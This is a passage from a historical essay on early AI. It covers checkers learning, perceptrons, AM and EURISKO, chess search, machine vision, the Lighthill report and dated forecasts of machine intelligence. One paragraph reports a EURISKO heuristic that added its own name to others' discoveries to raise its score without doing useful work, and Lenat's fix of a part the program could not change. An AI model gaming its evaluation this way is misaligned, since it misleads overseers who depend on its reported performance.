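Samuel also tested a simpler method, which he called rote learning. The program saved positions it had encountered, along with the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a saved position whose score already came from looking three moves ahead, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. The collection grew to about 53,000 positions at an average of 3.8 words each, or some 200,000 words. This was six times the largest main memory sold with the IBM 704, so Samuel had to keep the positions on magnetic tape. To save space and time, the program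 sorted the positions and dropped those it seldom used. Rote learning helped most in openings, where the same positions keep coming up, and made the program a better-than-average novice.

With the weighted formula, Samuel's checkers program needed eight to ten hours of play to become better at the game than Samuel. This result contradicts the claim that a machine can never do better than its programmer, although Samuel was not an expert player. Minsky called the program the outstanding example of a game-playing program that matched average human ability. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut, and newspapers treated this as a victory over a champion. Nealey won the rematch, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against two of the best players in the world.

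In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel replaced the weighted sum with tables that could represent how features work in combination. A weighted sum cannot express that a feature is good in one kind of position and bad in another. The program also searched much deeper by ignoring unpromising lines of play. It played far better but still could not outplay checkers masters. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel wrote that two basic assumptions of his earlier work now looked untenable. He also wrote that new hardware was sure to make much of the programming effort obsolete, because so much of it had gone into getting around limits of speed and memory.

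The program had another limit that faster hardware would not have removed. It could choose among Samuel's 38 terms but could not invent new ones. Samuel thought the program should ideally generate its own terms, but he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so.

### The perceptron and its critics

Rosenblatt's perceptron learned by changing the strength of the connections between artificial neurons. In July 1958 he demonstrated a simulation of it on an IBM 704 computer. After about fifty trials, the simulation learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be aware of its own existence.

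In his 1959 report, Good based his doubts about the mathematics on what he had heard from two people at IBM who had attended Rosenblatt's talk at a symposium in England the previous November. They told him that Rosenblatt had described his new theorems as replacing the old ones, and had then said that the new ones were wrong too. Good still thought the theorems worth pursuing, because correct ones would greatly reduce the number of simulations needed. He also noted that the idea was not entirely new. A. M. Uttley had already used one of Rosenblatt's reinforcement rules, under which unreinforced connections gradually weaken, in a small machine with nine photocells that learned to recognise T-shaped shadows.

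Rosenblatt and others soon had a better rule and a correct theorem. In this later version, each weight changes only when the machine makes a mistake:

new weight = old weight + (correct answer − machine's answer) × input

The machine's inputs and answers are each 0 or 1. If it answers 0 when it should have answered 1, the weight of every active connection goes up by 1. If it answers 1 when it should have answered 0, each of those weights goes down by 1. The theorem guarantees that if any set of weights classifies all the training examples correctly, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of mistakes. *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons* (Kesten, 1963) addressed the corresponding question for perceptrons with more layers. Good's report was therefore a fair account of the position at the end of 1958, but it is a poor guide to the later theory.

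The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory also built the machine, the Mark I Perceptron, and demonstrated it in 1960. The Mark I had a grid of 400 photocells, 512 association units and 8 response units. It stored its weights in variable resistors, which small electric motors turned during training. Its parts worked at the same time, so it didn't have to go through the units one by one as the 704 did.

Uhr and Vossler, in *A Pattern Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators*, found that machines with random connections were relatively poor at identifying patterns. Another researcher's improved version did better, but its connections were essentially no longer random. Minsky had explained in 1961 that a perceptron can only add up the evidence from its association units, and that random wiring is very unlikely to produce units that respond to anything abstract. He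 doubted that such a machine would ever recognise the class of figures with two separate parts. To recognise a shape of any size in any position, it would need to have seen examples in practically every size and position.

In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, turned these objections into proofs. The simplest case has two photocells, A and B, and the machine should answer 1 if exactly one of them is lit. Suppose each photocell feeds the response unit directly, with weights *a* and *b*, and that the unit answers 1 when its total input is more than a threshold *θ*. The four possible cases require:

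- neither lit: 0 ≤ *θ*
- only A lit: *a* > *θ*
- only B lit: *b* > *θ*
- both lit: *a* + *b* ≤ *θ*

Since *θ* is not negative, adding the two middle lines gives *a* + *b* > 2*θ* ≥ *θ*. This contradicts the last line, so no weights will work, however long the training lasts. An extra association unit connected to both photocells solves the problem. But Minsky and Papert proved that at least one association unit must be connected to every point on a larger grid to tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, the units need more and more connections as the grid grows, so a design that works on a small grid fails on a large one.

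Faster computers would not have got round these proofs, which apply to machines with only one layer of adjustable weights. A network with several such layers can do both tasks, but nobody at the time had an efficient way to train one, because a mistake at the output does not show which of the earlier weights was responsible. This is the credit-assignment problem again. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending the work to more layers would be sterile. In the 1980s researchers showed that such networks could be trained with backpropagation, a method that uses calculus to work out each weight's share of the error. Minsky had also doubted in 1961 that learning through many small statistical adjustments should play a central part in AI, but the language models of the 2020s learn that way.

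### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program for discovering mathematical concepts, in Lisp on a PDP-10 for his 1976 Stanford doctorate. AM did not prove theorems. It began with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and set operations, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding new concepts and judging how interesting they were. It kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons for doing it. It repeatedly chose the task with the best reasons, applied the relevant heuristics, and added any new tasks they suggested to the list. A long run took roughly an hour of processor time.

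One of AM's routes went from sets to prime numbers. AM had a definition that made two lists equal if their first items matched and the rest of each list passed the same test. It dropped the requirement about first items, which left a looser test that two lists pass whenever they have the same length. This gave it something like the idea of number. It went on to addition and multiplication, and reached the idea of divisors by running multiplication backwards. One of its heuristics was to look at extreme cases, so AM looked at numbers with very few divisors, and those with exactly two are the primes. It then conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way.

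Lenat reported that AM produced fewer interesting ideas as it moved away from its starting point. Its heuristics suited sets and simple operations, but number theory needed different ones. AM could create new concepts but not new heuristics. Lenat therefore began EURISKO in the late 1970s and represented its heuristics as concepts that other heuristics could examine, change and combine.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget. Lenat ran the program overnight on Xerox workstations, where it simulated thousands of battles, and each morning he reviewed the results and removed bad ideas. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat credited himself with about 60 percent of the first win and EURISKO with 40 percent.

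EURISKO's ability to change its own rules also caused trouble. The program gave each heuristic a value that depended partly on what the heuristic had helped to discover. One heuristic looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of their creators, which raised its value without its having done anything useful. Lenat dealt with such cases by keeping a small part of the program that EURISKO could not change. The fixed term for piece advantage in Samuel's checkers program had served a similar purpose, and in both cases a person had to decide which parts the program could not change.

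Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a critical study of AM in 1984. They found that different parts of Lenat's dissertation gave inconsistent descriptions of how the program worked. The dissertation presented AM as a simple system guided by general heuristics, but some steps seemed to depend on special procedures, or on rules so narrow that they might have been useful for only one discovery. Anyone who writes a program to discover something already well known can unintentionally build the answer into its starting rules, and nobody could rule this out for AM from the published account.

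Lenat and John Seely Brown, of Xerox, gave their own explanation of AM's success in the same period. Lisp's notation is close to that of elementary mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp definition often produces another meaningful mathematical idea, as with the test for equal lists. Once the definitions became longer, most changes produced nonsense. Heuristics were long pieces of Lisp from the start, so EURISKO made no progress with them until Lenat devised a new language in which small changes were again likely to produce something meaningful. Friedberg had faced the same difficulty with Herman, where changing one instruction almost never improved a program.

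### How much of Good's loop each program had

Good's loop needs a machine that produces new designs, identifies the better ones, and becomes a better designer as a result. The last condition corresponds to what he called type II learning in 1959, in which the method of improvement itself improves.

Friedberg's Learner generated and tested new programs, but those programs only processed bits, and none became part of the Learner. After several hundred thousand trials, it searched no better than at the start. The perceptron adjusted its weights, but a person had to supply the right answers. It could not change its wiring or learning rule, and learning to read letters did not help it design perceptrons.

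In Samuel's program, one improvement to the scoring formula helped to produce the next, because a better formula gave more accurate scores at the end of the look-ahead, and the program used those scores to correct the formula. This could continue only until the program had found the best weights for the terms Samuel had written. The program never changed its rules for averaging and searching.

AM used its discoveries to make further discoveries, but its heuristics stayed the same. EURISKO changed its heuristics, including those that changed other heuristics, and so came closest to type II learning. It lacked a dependable way to tell whether a new heuristic was better than the old one. In the war game, much of this evaluation came from simulated battles, and Lenat did the rest himself every morning. He also used EURISKO to look for new microchip designs, but it never designed the computer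 it ran on.

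## Why search and vision used up the machines

EURISKO and the programs before it spent most of their time trying possibilities, nearly all of them useless. Programs that played chess, proved theorems or planned a robot's movements worked in much the same way, and each extra step they looked ahead multiplied the number of possibilities. Programs that interpreted pictures were slow because they first had to do arithmetic on tens of thousands of points, before they could compare possible interpretations.

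### Looking further ahead

If a program has *b* choices at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, the number of cases is

*b* × *b* × … × *b* = *b*ᵈ

Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion, and *b* the branching factor. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Chess programmers count each player's turn as one ply, so a program that considers its own move and the opponent's reply looks two plies ahead. The table gives the number of final positions and the time they take at ten positions a second, about the speed of the best American chess program in 1967.

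| Plies ahead | Every position | Time | With ideal pruning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 2 minutes | 69 | 7 seconds |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 42 hours | 2,449 | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 5.8 years | 85,749 | 2.4 hours |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 7,100 years | 3 million | 3.5 days |

If a program examines every position, searching four plies deeper, or two more moves by each player, multiplies the work by 1.5 million. A computer a million times as fast could therefore search not quite four plies deeper in the same time.

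Pruning means skipping moves that cannot affect the decision. Suppose a chess program has found that one move leads to an even game. It then examines a second move and finds that one of the opponent's replies wins the program's queen. It can reject the second move without examining the other 34 replies, because that one reply already makes it worse than the first. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, after alpha and beta, the two numbers that record the best result each player is already sure of. It always reaches the same decision as a full search.

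If the program always examines the best move first, it needs only one good reply to each bad move, which saves nearly all the work on every second ply. The work then grows roughly as *b*^(*d*/2), and a million-fold speed-up lets the program search nearly eight plies deeper. But a program that could always pick out the best move would not need to search. With moves in random order, the work grows roughly as *b*^(3*d*/4), and the same speed-up adds about five plies. Good programs come fairly close to the best case by trying captures early and by starting with the move that looked best in a shallower search.

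### Chess from the IBM 704 to Deep Blue

In 1950 Shannon described two ways to program chess. A program could examine every move to a fixed depth, or pick a few plausible moves and follow those further. The early programs had to be selective. Alex Bernstein's program at IBM, which played full games on the ordinary board, considered seven plausible moves at each of four plies. Each search reached 7⁴, or 2,401, final positions and took about eight minutes. With ideal pruning, the program could have considered all 35 moves at every ply by examining 48 more final positions.

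Tournament chess players have ratings on a scale where a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about three points out of four against them. Masters have ratings of 2,200 or higher.

| Program and machine | Year | Positions per second | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's program, IBM 704 | 1957 | about 5 | weak amateur |
| Kotok's program, IBM 7090 | 1962 | about 18 | beginner with some experience |
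| MacHack VI, PDP-6 | 1967 | about 10 | club player, about 1,450 |
| Chess 4.x, Control Data Cyber 176 | 1977 | a few thousand | expert, above 2,000 |
| Belle, special-purpose chess machine | 1983 | about 160,000 | master, about 2,250 |
| Deep Thought, special-purpose chips | 1988 | about 700,000 | grandmaster, about 2,550 |
| Deep Blue, special-purpose chips | 1997 | about 200 million | beat the world champion |

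MacHack, Richard Greenblatt's chess program at MIT, examined fewer positions per second than the program Alan Kotok had written there five years earlier, but it played much better. It spent its time choosing which moves to follow. In tournaments it normally considered 15 moves at each of the first two plies, 9 at each of the next two and 7 at the fifth, or about 128,000 lines of play. A full search to the same depth has 52 million.

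A program that examines only selected moves may discard the best one. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his reply to Lighthill's report, McCarthy wrote that chess programs usually went wrong by failing to examine a line of play, and less often by misjudging a position. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University switched to a full search with pruning in their program, Chess 4.0. A later version won the Minnesota Open on a Cyber 176. By the formula, that machine's twenty-fold gain in speed added less than one ply to a full search and 1.7 plies to a search with ideal pruning.

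Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories, had versions of it that searched to different depths play each other, and found that an extra ply typically added about 200 rating points. With ideal pruning, each extra ply takes about six times as much computing. If computers become ten times as fast every five years, the rate Moravec gave for components, a program gains about 1.3 plies, or some 260 points, in that time. From MacHack in 1967 to Deep Blue in 1997, chess programs gained about 225 points every five years. The two figures are close partly by luck, since special chips and better programming also contributed and the ratings come from different pools of players. Still, exponentially faster hardware gave steady improvement in chess, where the computing needed grows exponentially with search depth.

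Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in the three minutes it had for a typical move. A full search of that size reaches nearly 7 plies, and an ideally pruned one nearly 14. IBM's team reported an average of about 12, plus much deeper searches of forcing lines. Most of the speed came from 480 chips that could do only chess. Moravec put the machine's general-purpose power at 1,000 MIPS and the chips' power at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. The chips therefore added between four and five plies.

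Deep search suits chess because a program can judge a position quickly and fairly well by counting pieces. Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so a million-fold speed-up adds only two and a half plies of full search, and nobody knew a quick way to judge a Go position. McCarthy thought that even master-level chess would probably have to wait until programs could handle general patterns of pieces. Belle became a master without that ability, but he was right about the value of patterns. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned to judge positions by playing against itself, beat the leading chess program while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with its opponent's 70 million.

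### Five programs and their machines

Outside chess, researchers made their programs finish in a reasonable time by keeping the task small.

| Program | Computer | Memory | Running time | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist, 1956 | JOHNNIAC | 4,096 words, plus a magnetic drum | under a minute to 45 minutes a proof | elementary theorems in logic |
| SHRDLU, 1970 | PDP-6 | roughly 100,000 words | many seconds for some replies | conversation about blocks on a simulated table |
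| Shakey, 1971 | PDP-10 | nearly 200,000 words | one to two minutes to plan a few actions | moving boxes between a few bare rooms |
| Harpy, 1976 | PDP-10 | much of the machine's main memory | 28 million instructions per second of speech | 1,011 words in a fixed grammar |
| Stanford Cart, 1979 | PDP-10 (KL10) | about 3.5 million bits for the pictures at one stop | 10 to 15 minutes a metre | crossing a space where nothing moved |

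Newell and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at RAND, for RAND's JOHNNIAC, a computer of the type von Neumann had designed at Princeton. The program worked backwards from the theorem to be proved. To prove B, it looked for an established theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that finding the proofs by trying all possible proofs in order of length would take hundreds of thousands of years. Most of the program's failures came when it ran out of memory or time, but more of either would not have helped for long, because the number of possible proofs multiplies with each step, as the number of chess positions does.

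Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, at MIT, answered questions and obeyed typed commands in English. Its vocabulary was about 200 words. If someone asked it to pick up a block that had another on top, it worked out that it had to move the upper one first. It answered every question from a complete record of the table, so when a sentence had two possible meanings, it could often check which one fitted the blocks. This check was quick because there were only a dozen objects, but even for a world that small, SHRDLU needed about three times the largest memory that IBM sold with the 7090.

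Shakey was a wheeled robot with a television camera at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Its planner, STRIPS, had a list of actions, each with the conditions it required and the changes it made. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10 billion possible ten-step plans. STRIPS avoided most of them by comparing the current state with the goal and considering only actions that would remove a difference between the two. It still took one to two minutes to find plans of a few steps, and spent most of that time proving that an action's conditions were true. SRI made the camera's images easier to interpret by using large, plainly painted boxes and putting dark strips along the bottom of the walls.

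Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre wrote at Carnegie Mellon, shows how much restricting the task can reduce the computation. If any of 1,011 words may follow any other, there are about 10¹⁵ possible five-word sentences. Harpy accepted only sentences that fitted a grammar for requests about a collection of documents, which left an average of about 33 possible words at each point, or 39 million five-word sentences. Lowerre combined the grammar and the pronunciations into one network of about 15,000 states. As the sound came in, Harpy followed many paths through the network at once and dropped any whose score fell too far behind the best. This method, beam search, can drop the correct path if its early scores are poor, but it keeps the work per second of speech roughly constant. Harpy understood about 95 percent of the test sentences from five speakers. On a machine that did a million instructions a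 second, it needed 28 seconds for each second of speech.

According to Moravec, by 1992 a successor at Carnegie Mellon called Sphinx II could recognize several thousand words spoken by any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with special circuits that supplied another 100 MIPS. It had learned its models of words from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers.

### Why pictures were expensive

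The cost of basic work on pictures does not explode. It is a product:

instructions per second = points in a picture × operations on each point × instructions per operation × pictures per second

A picture of 256 by 256 points has 65,536 points. If finding an edge takes 100 instructions at each point, processing the whole picture takes about 6.6 million instructions, and processing ten pictures a second takes about 66 million instructions per second (MIPS). Doubling the picture's height and width quadruples the number of instructions, and adding a second such operation doubles it. A computer a million times as fast can therefore do a million times as much image processing, but in chess it can search only a few plies deeper.

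Even the smallest useful vision task needed more computing than the machines could provide. A chess program on a slow computer can still play, though badly, by looking two plies ahead, but a robot on a slow computer has to stop. The robot also has fewer safe ways to save work, because its program cannot rule out an obstacle in any part of a picture without processing that part. Moravec's estimate that a PDP-10 fell short of human vision by a factor of 100,000 or more rests on this computing requirement.

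Hans Moravec programmed the Stanford Cart, a robot vehicle, to steer using a camera. At each stop, the camera took nine pictures from different positions along a rail, and the program calculated the distance to obstacles from how much they shifted between pictures. It then planned a path and moved the cart about a metre. In 1979 the cart crossed a 20-metre room full of chairs in about five hours. Outdoors, it took so long that shadows moved between stops, which caused the program to make errors.

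To move at walking pace, the Cart needed a computer about a thousand times as fast as its KL10, since a person walks a metre in less than a second. The KL10 is usually rated at about 2 MIPS, less than Moravec's 1978 chart suggests, which puts the requirement at about 2,000 MIPS. This fits fairly well with the scale Moravec later drew up from thirty years of robot vision. He thought 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a grey patch with a complicated pattern, 100 MIPS to follow a road and 1,000 MIPS for a rough sense of the space around a robot. Finding objects in clutter needed 10,000 MIPS, though programs had done it at 10 MIPS by taking an hour or so. The least demanding tasks are possible at such low speeds because the program can ignore most of the picture.

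A program also has to search when it interprets the edges in a picture. In a line drawing of solid objects, each line can be read in four ways, as an outward fold, an inward fold, or the outline of a surface on one side or the other. A drawing of a cube has nine visible lines, so it has 4⁹, or 262,144, possible readings. Most of these are geometrically impossible, and in 1972 David Waltz at MIT showed that a program could remove nearly all of them by checking which readings neighbouring corners allow. Real photographs are harder because the program detects some false edges and misses some real ones.

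### Lighthill's report

By the early 1970s the University of Edinburgh had one of Britain's two main AI groups and wanted to buy a PDP-10. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, which reprints the report and the published replies, mentions this request as background. In September 1971 Brian Flowers, chairman of the Science Research Council (SRC), which paid for most university science, wrote to Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids who had no background in AI. Agar's archival study *What is science for?* (2020) reports that Lighthill charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day. Lighthill acknowledged the writings or comments of some fifty people, including I. J. Good.

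He divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that he called building robots. He found respectable but disappointing progress in the first two, but thought the bridge, which covered most of what AI researchers regarded as their subject, had failed. Hand-eye robots could not do tasks that an octopus can learn. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs, and he credited even that to the people who had written the formulas for scoring positions.

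Lighthill identified one general cause, the failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. He was thinking mainly of how the number of combinations grows with a program's store of knowledge. If a program has 100 facts and may need any five of them together, there are about 75 million combinations. With 1,000 facts there are about 8 trillion, so ten times the knowledge makes the search over 100,000 times as long. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". Programs escaped it only when people put in a lot of detailed knowledge about one subject, which he saw as a serious setback for the idea of general machine intelligence.

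SHRDLU was the hardest case for him because it had made some researchers optimistic again. He praised Winograd's thesis warmly, but noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for a slow conversation about a tabletop. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider world.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, called the combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument. He wrote that AI researchers had known about the problem for years, and that AI would be a dull subject if computers could become intelligent through huge random searches. To him, the interesting question was how to express knowledge so that a program could use it to avoid searching, and it did not matter that the knowledge came from people. Nobody could yet know whether this would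 work with very large amounts of knowledge.

McCarthy made much the same point. He argued that "heuristic" ordinarily means a device for reducing the combinatorial explosion, so researchers had been working on the problem from the beginning. He admitted that some had briefly expected too much from general methods of theorem proving. Lighthill had also praised an automatic landing system that used conventional engineering and did better than human pilots. McCarthy answered that it relied on radio signals and an already cleared runway, and that a system that had to find a dirt strip visually and check it for cows would need AI.

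Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' work but had not asked for their opinions. Michie compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test ideas about aerodynamics and do not judge by whether they can fly.

Both sides agreed that general methods had mostly failed and that successful programs depended on knowledge of their subject. Lighthill concluded that general AI was not a coherent field, while Sutherland and McCarthy thought the field was about representing knowledge. Lighthill's remark about computer power was too sweeping. It holds for blind search through proofs, but faster machines kept producing stronger chess play for decades. He also thought that programs could learn to recognise words from many speakers only with a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits, and this was soon out of date.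 He was right to doubt that SHRDLU could be extended, since neither Winograd nor anyone else turned it into a program that could talk about the world in general.

McCarthy was not satisfied with AI either. He accused much of it of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and reports it without explaining how it was done or what others can learn from it. He also bet £250 that a chess program would beat the Scottish chess master David Levy by 1978, and lost that August when Levy beat the Northwestern program.

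Edinburgh asked for a PDP-10 as much for the software it could run as for its speed. Michie wrote that British researchers needed the American machine mainly to run the programs and languages that the big American laboratories were producing. Sutherland thought British work was about seven years behind and believed no group in the country would get far without a PDP-10.

### What happened to the money

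Lighthill's advice suited the SRC. Agar found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report in advance, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer "quite a strong" one. Agar also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. In May 1973, Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, and ten other American researchers wrote to Flowers in protest.

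According to Chilton Computing, the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. In 1982 Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had broadly supported Lighthill in 1973, and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a significant increase in Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Government money for AI then returned through the Alvey Programme, a national computing research plan. In November 1982 Lighthill, who was not a neutral judge of his own report, wrote that it had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by changing how the university organised it.

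Popular histories often treat the report as the start of an "AI winter" that spread well beyond Britain. Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023). According to his lecture slides, membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership measures interest more than money, and American figures cannot show what happened to British grants, so his evidence is compatible with a real decline in Britain. In a sequel in *Communications of the ACM*, he dates the real winter to the collapse of a government-funded boom in the 1980s.

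MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon went through a funding "frost", as the podcast network TWiT put it in its summary of an interview with Haigh. They had depended on generous support from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and since 1969 Congress had pressed the department to pay only for research with a military use. In 1976 the Harpy system met ARPA's speech recognition targets with less than a third of the computing the agency had allowed, but ARPA still declined to fund the next stage.

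## The dated forecasts and how they turned out

ARPA could judge whether Harpy had succeeded because it had set numerical targets and a deadline in advance. People who forecast machine intelligence seldom set such targets. They gave a date and a phrase such as "general intelligence", so later readers have had to decide what would have counted as success. Open Philanthropy reread most of the original texts, and several famous lines read differently in context.

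| Forecaster | Claim | Date implied | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | after five minutes of questions, an average questioner has at most a 70 percent chance of telling the computer from the person | about 2000 | guesses about storage and programming effort | not by 2000; yes by 2025 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | a computer will be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics value, and most theories in psychology will be programs | 1967 | programs that already worked | none by 1967; chess in 1997 |
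| Good, 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | neuron counts, component speeds, early programs | no |
| Licklider, 1960 | machines alone will not do "much thinking or problem solving of military significance" until 1980 | 1980 | an Air Force study group | they did very little in 1980 either |
| Simon, 1960 | machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | programs that already worked | no, and not by 2026 |
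| Good, 1962 | an intelligence explosion | 1978 | neuron counts and programs | no |
| Good, 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" within the century | by 2000 | as in 1962 | no |
| Minsky, 1967 | within a generation, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | 1990s | programs that already worked | not in the 1990s; much closer by 2026 |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life*, 1970 | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1973 to 1978 | none given | no; Minsky denied saying it |
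| Good, 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | the history of computers | no |
| Moravec, 1976 | a million dollars will put "human equivalence within reach" in ten years | 1986 | a hardware calculation | the price arrived about 2000, without the intelligence |

Only Moravec calculated his date from hardware. Good counted neurons and estimated how fast components would become, but he did not calculate his dates from those numbers. Turing estimated that sixty programmers might fill the necessary storage in fifty years, and his forecast also looked about fifty years ahead, but he did not connect the two.

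Simon, Newell and Minsky based their forecasts on what programs could already do. Just before his 1967 forecast, Minsky listed machines that played games, learned to play them, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary sentences. This reasoning works only if the remaining problems are about as hard as the solved ones. But researchers had started with the easier problems, and the combinatorial explosion made the rest much harder than they looked.

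Forecasts of this kind nearly stopped after 1970. The collection that Open Philanthropy used has only three published forecasts of human-level machines from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz, who had worked on line drawings at MIT. All three extrapolated computer power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. The collection is incomplete, since it leaves out Solomonoff's 1985 timetable.

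### Simon's two forecasts

Simon gave the ten-year forecasts in a talk in November 1957, and he and Newell published them early the next year. In the same talk he made a broader prediction, that machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds, but he said only that this would happen in "a visible future".

The chess forecast came true thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The theorem forecast came partly true almost as late, in 1996, when a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra open since the 1930s. People had posed the question, so the program proved the theorem but did not quite discover it. Nobody can say exactly when the music forecast came true, because that depends on which critics one asks. The psychology forecast failed, and most theories in the subject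 are still stated in words.

Simon and Newell allowed that the rules might bar a computer from competing at chess. Howard Campaigne of the US National Security Agency took up this point in a paper of about 1964, quoted by JF Ptak Science Books. He wanted people to build a thinking machine, as "a matter of self-respect", but he called the forecast of a machine champion "fatuous", because nobody lets a cyclist enter an Olympic footrace. He expected a ban on mechanical aids in chess to be a sign of progress. Chess organisers do now ban them, and Deep Blue beat the champion in a match but never held the title.

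Simon's better-known forecast, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, dates from 1960. He reprinted it in a 1965 book, so many later accounts give the wrong year and put the deadline at 1985 instead of 1980. Open Philanthropy doubts that he meant human-level intelligence, because he went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and providing face-to-face services.

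Comparative advantage doesn't weaken the technical claim, however. Suppose a machine keeps accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and digs ditches twice as fast. An hour of its digging saves two hours of a person's digging but gives up bookkeeping that would take a person a hundred hours, so the firm gives the accounts to the machine and the ditches to the person. Economists need the idea for cases like this, where one side is better at everything. Simon forecast both that people would still have jobs in 1980 and that machines would be technically able to do those jobs. The technical forecast was wrong in 1980, and even in 2026 no robot can do all the work of a plumber or a nurse. But he chose the exceptions well, since machines still do worst in rough physical surroundings.

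### What Minsky said, and what he probably didn't

The forecast of three to eight years comes from the journalist Brad Darrach's article about the robot Shakey. In it, Minsky also says the machine would educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. This forecast describes an intelligence explosion without using the term, and it would make Minsky the most extreme forecaster of the period.

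There are good reasons to distrust the quotation. Minsky denied it at the time, wrote a long rebuttal, and called it "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name, called Turing "Ronald", and described a robot that could explore the moon for months without help from Earth, although the real one could barely travel down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that his laboratory was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him.

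Minsky's account of what he believed instead is also doubtful. He said he had agreed with McCarthy's remark that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. Open Philanthropy found no record of Minsky endorsing this before 1981, and none of McCarthy saying anything like it before 1977. The estimate also does not fit the 1967 book, in which Minsky was "convinced" that a generation would be enough. He probably never promised a machine in eight years, but he was probably more optimistic in 1970 than he later remembered.

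Marvin Minsky's 1961 forecast is less famous and more careful than his 1967 one. He wrote that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time, and no machine had done so when he died in January 2016. A reader in late 2026 could defend the 1967 forecast as a description of the present, because programs now hold conversations, write software and prove new theorems, and few purely intellectual activities are entirely beyond them. On that reading, the forecast came true about thirty years late, if a generation means thirty years.

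### Two careful forecasts

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who soon afterwards ran the ARPA office that paid for much American AI research, wanted people and computers to work as partners. He took the date of 1980 from a group studying the Air Force's future research. If the group was right, he wrote, there would be about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it before machines could manage alone, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Almost no outcome could have contradicted such a wide range, but the caveat was sensible because his plan was worth following whichever number was right. The partnership has lasted far more than fifteen years.

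Turing's forecast is the easiest to score because he gave a test, a time limit and a percentage. No program met it in 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported an experiment in which people exchanged typed messages with a person and a language model for five minutes and then chose which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character, and 36 percent of the time without them. The threshold in Turing's forecast was 30 percent, so it came true about 25 years late.

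Turing also thought that 10⁹ bits of storage would be enough. The smaller of the two models that did well in the experiment, Meta's Llama 3.1, has 405 billion connections. At one byte each, they take up over 3,000 times as much storage as he allowed. Nobody has shown that a program within his limit can pass.

Turing never claimed that the test would show full human intelligence. In a BBC discussion in 1952, Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed that it would take at least a hundred years, which means 2052 or later. This is compatible with his earlier forecast, because a short chat with an ordinary person is much easier than a long examination by someone who knows the machine's weaknesses.

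### Good's moving date

In his December 1958 lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That is 13 to 30 years, or about 1972 to 1989 counting from the printed report. The range extends further on the late side than on the early side, which suits a project that could run decades late but could finish at most 20 years early.

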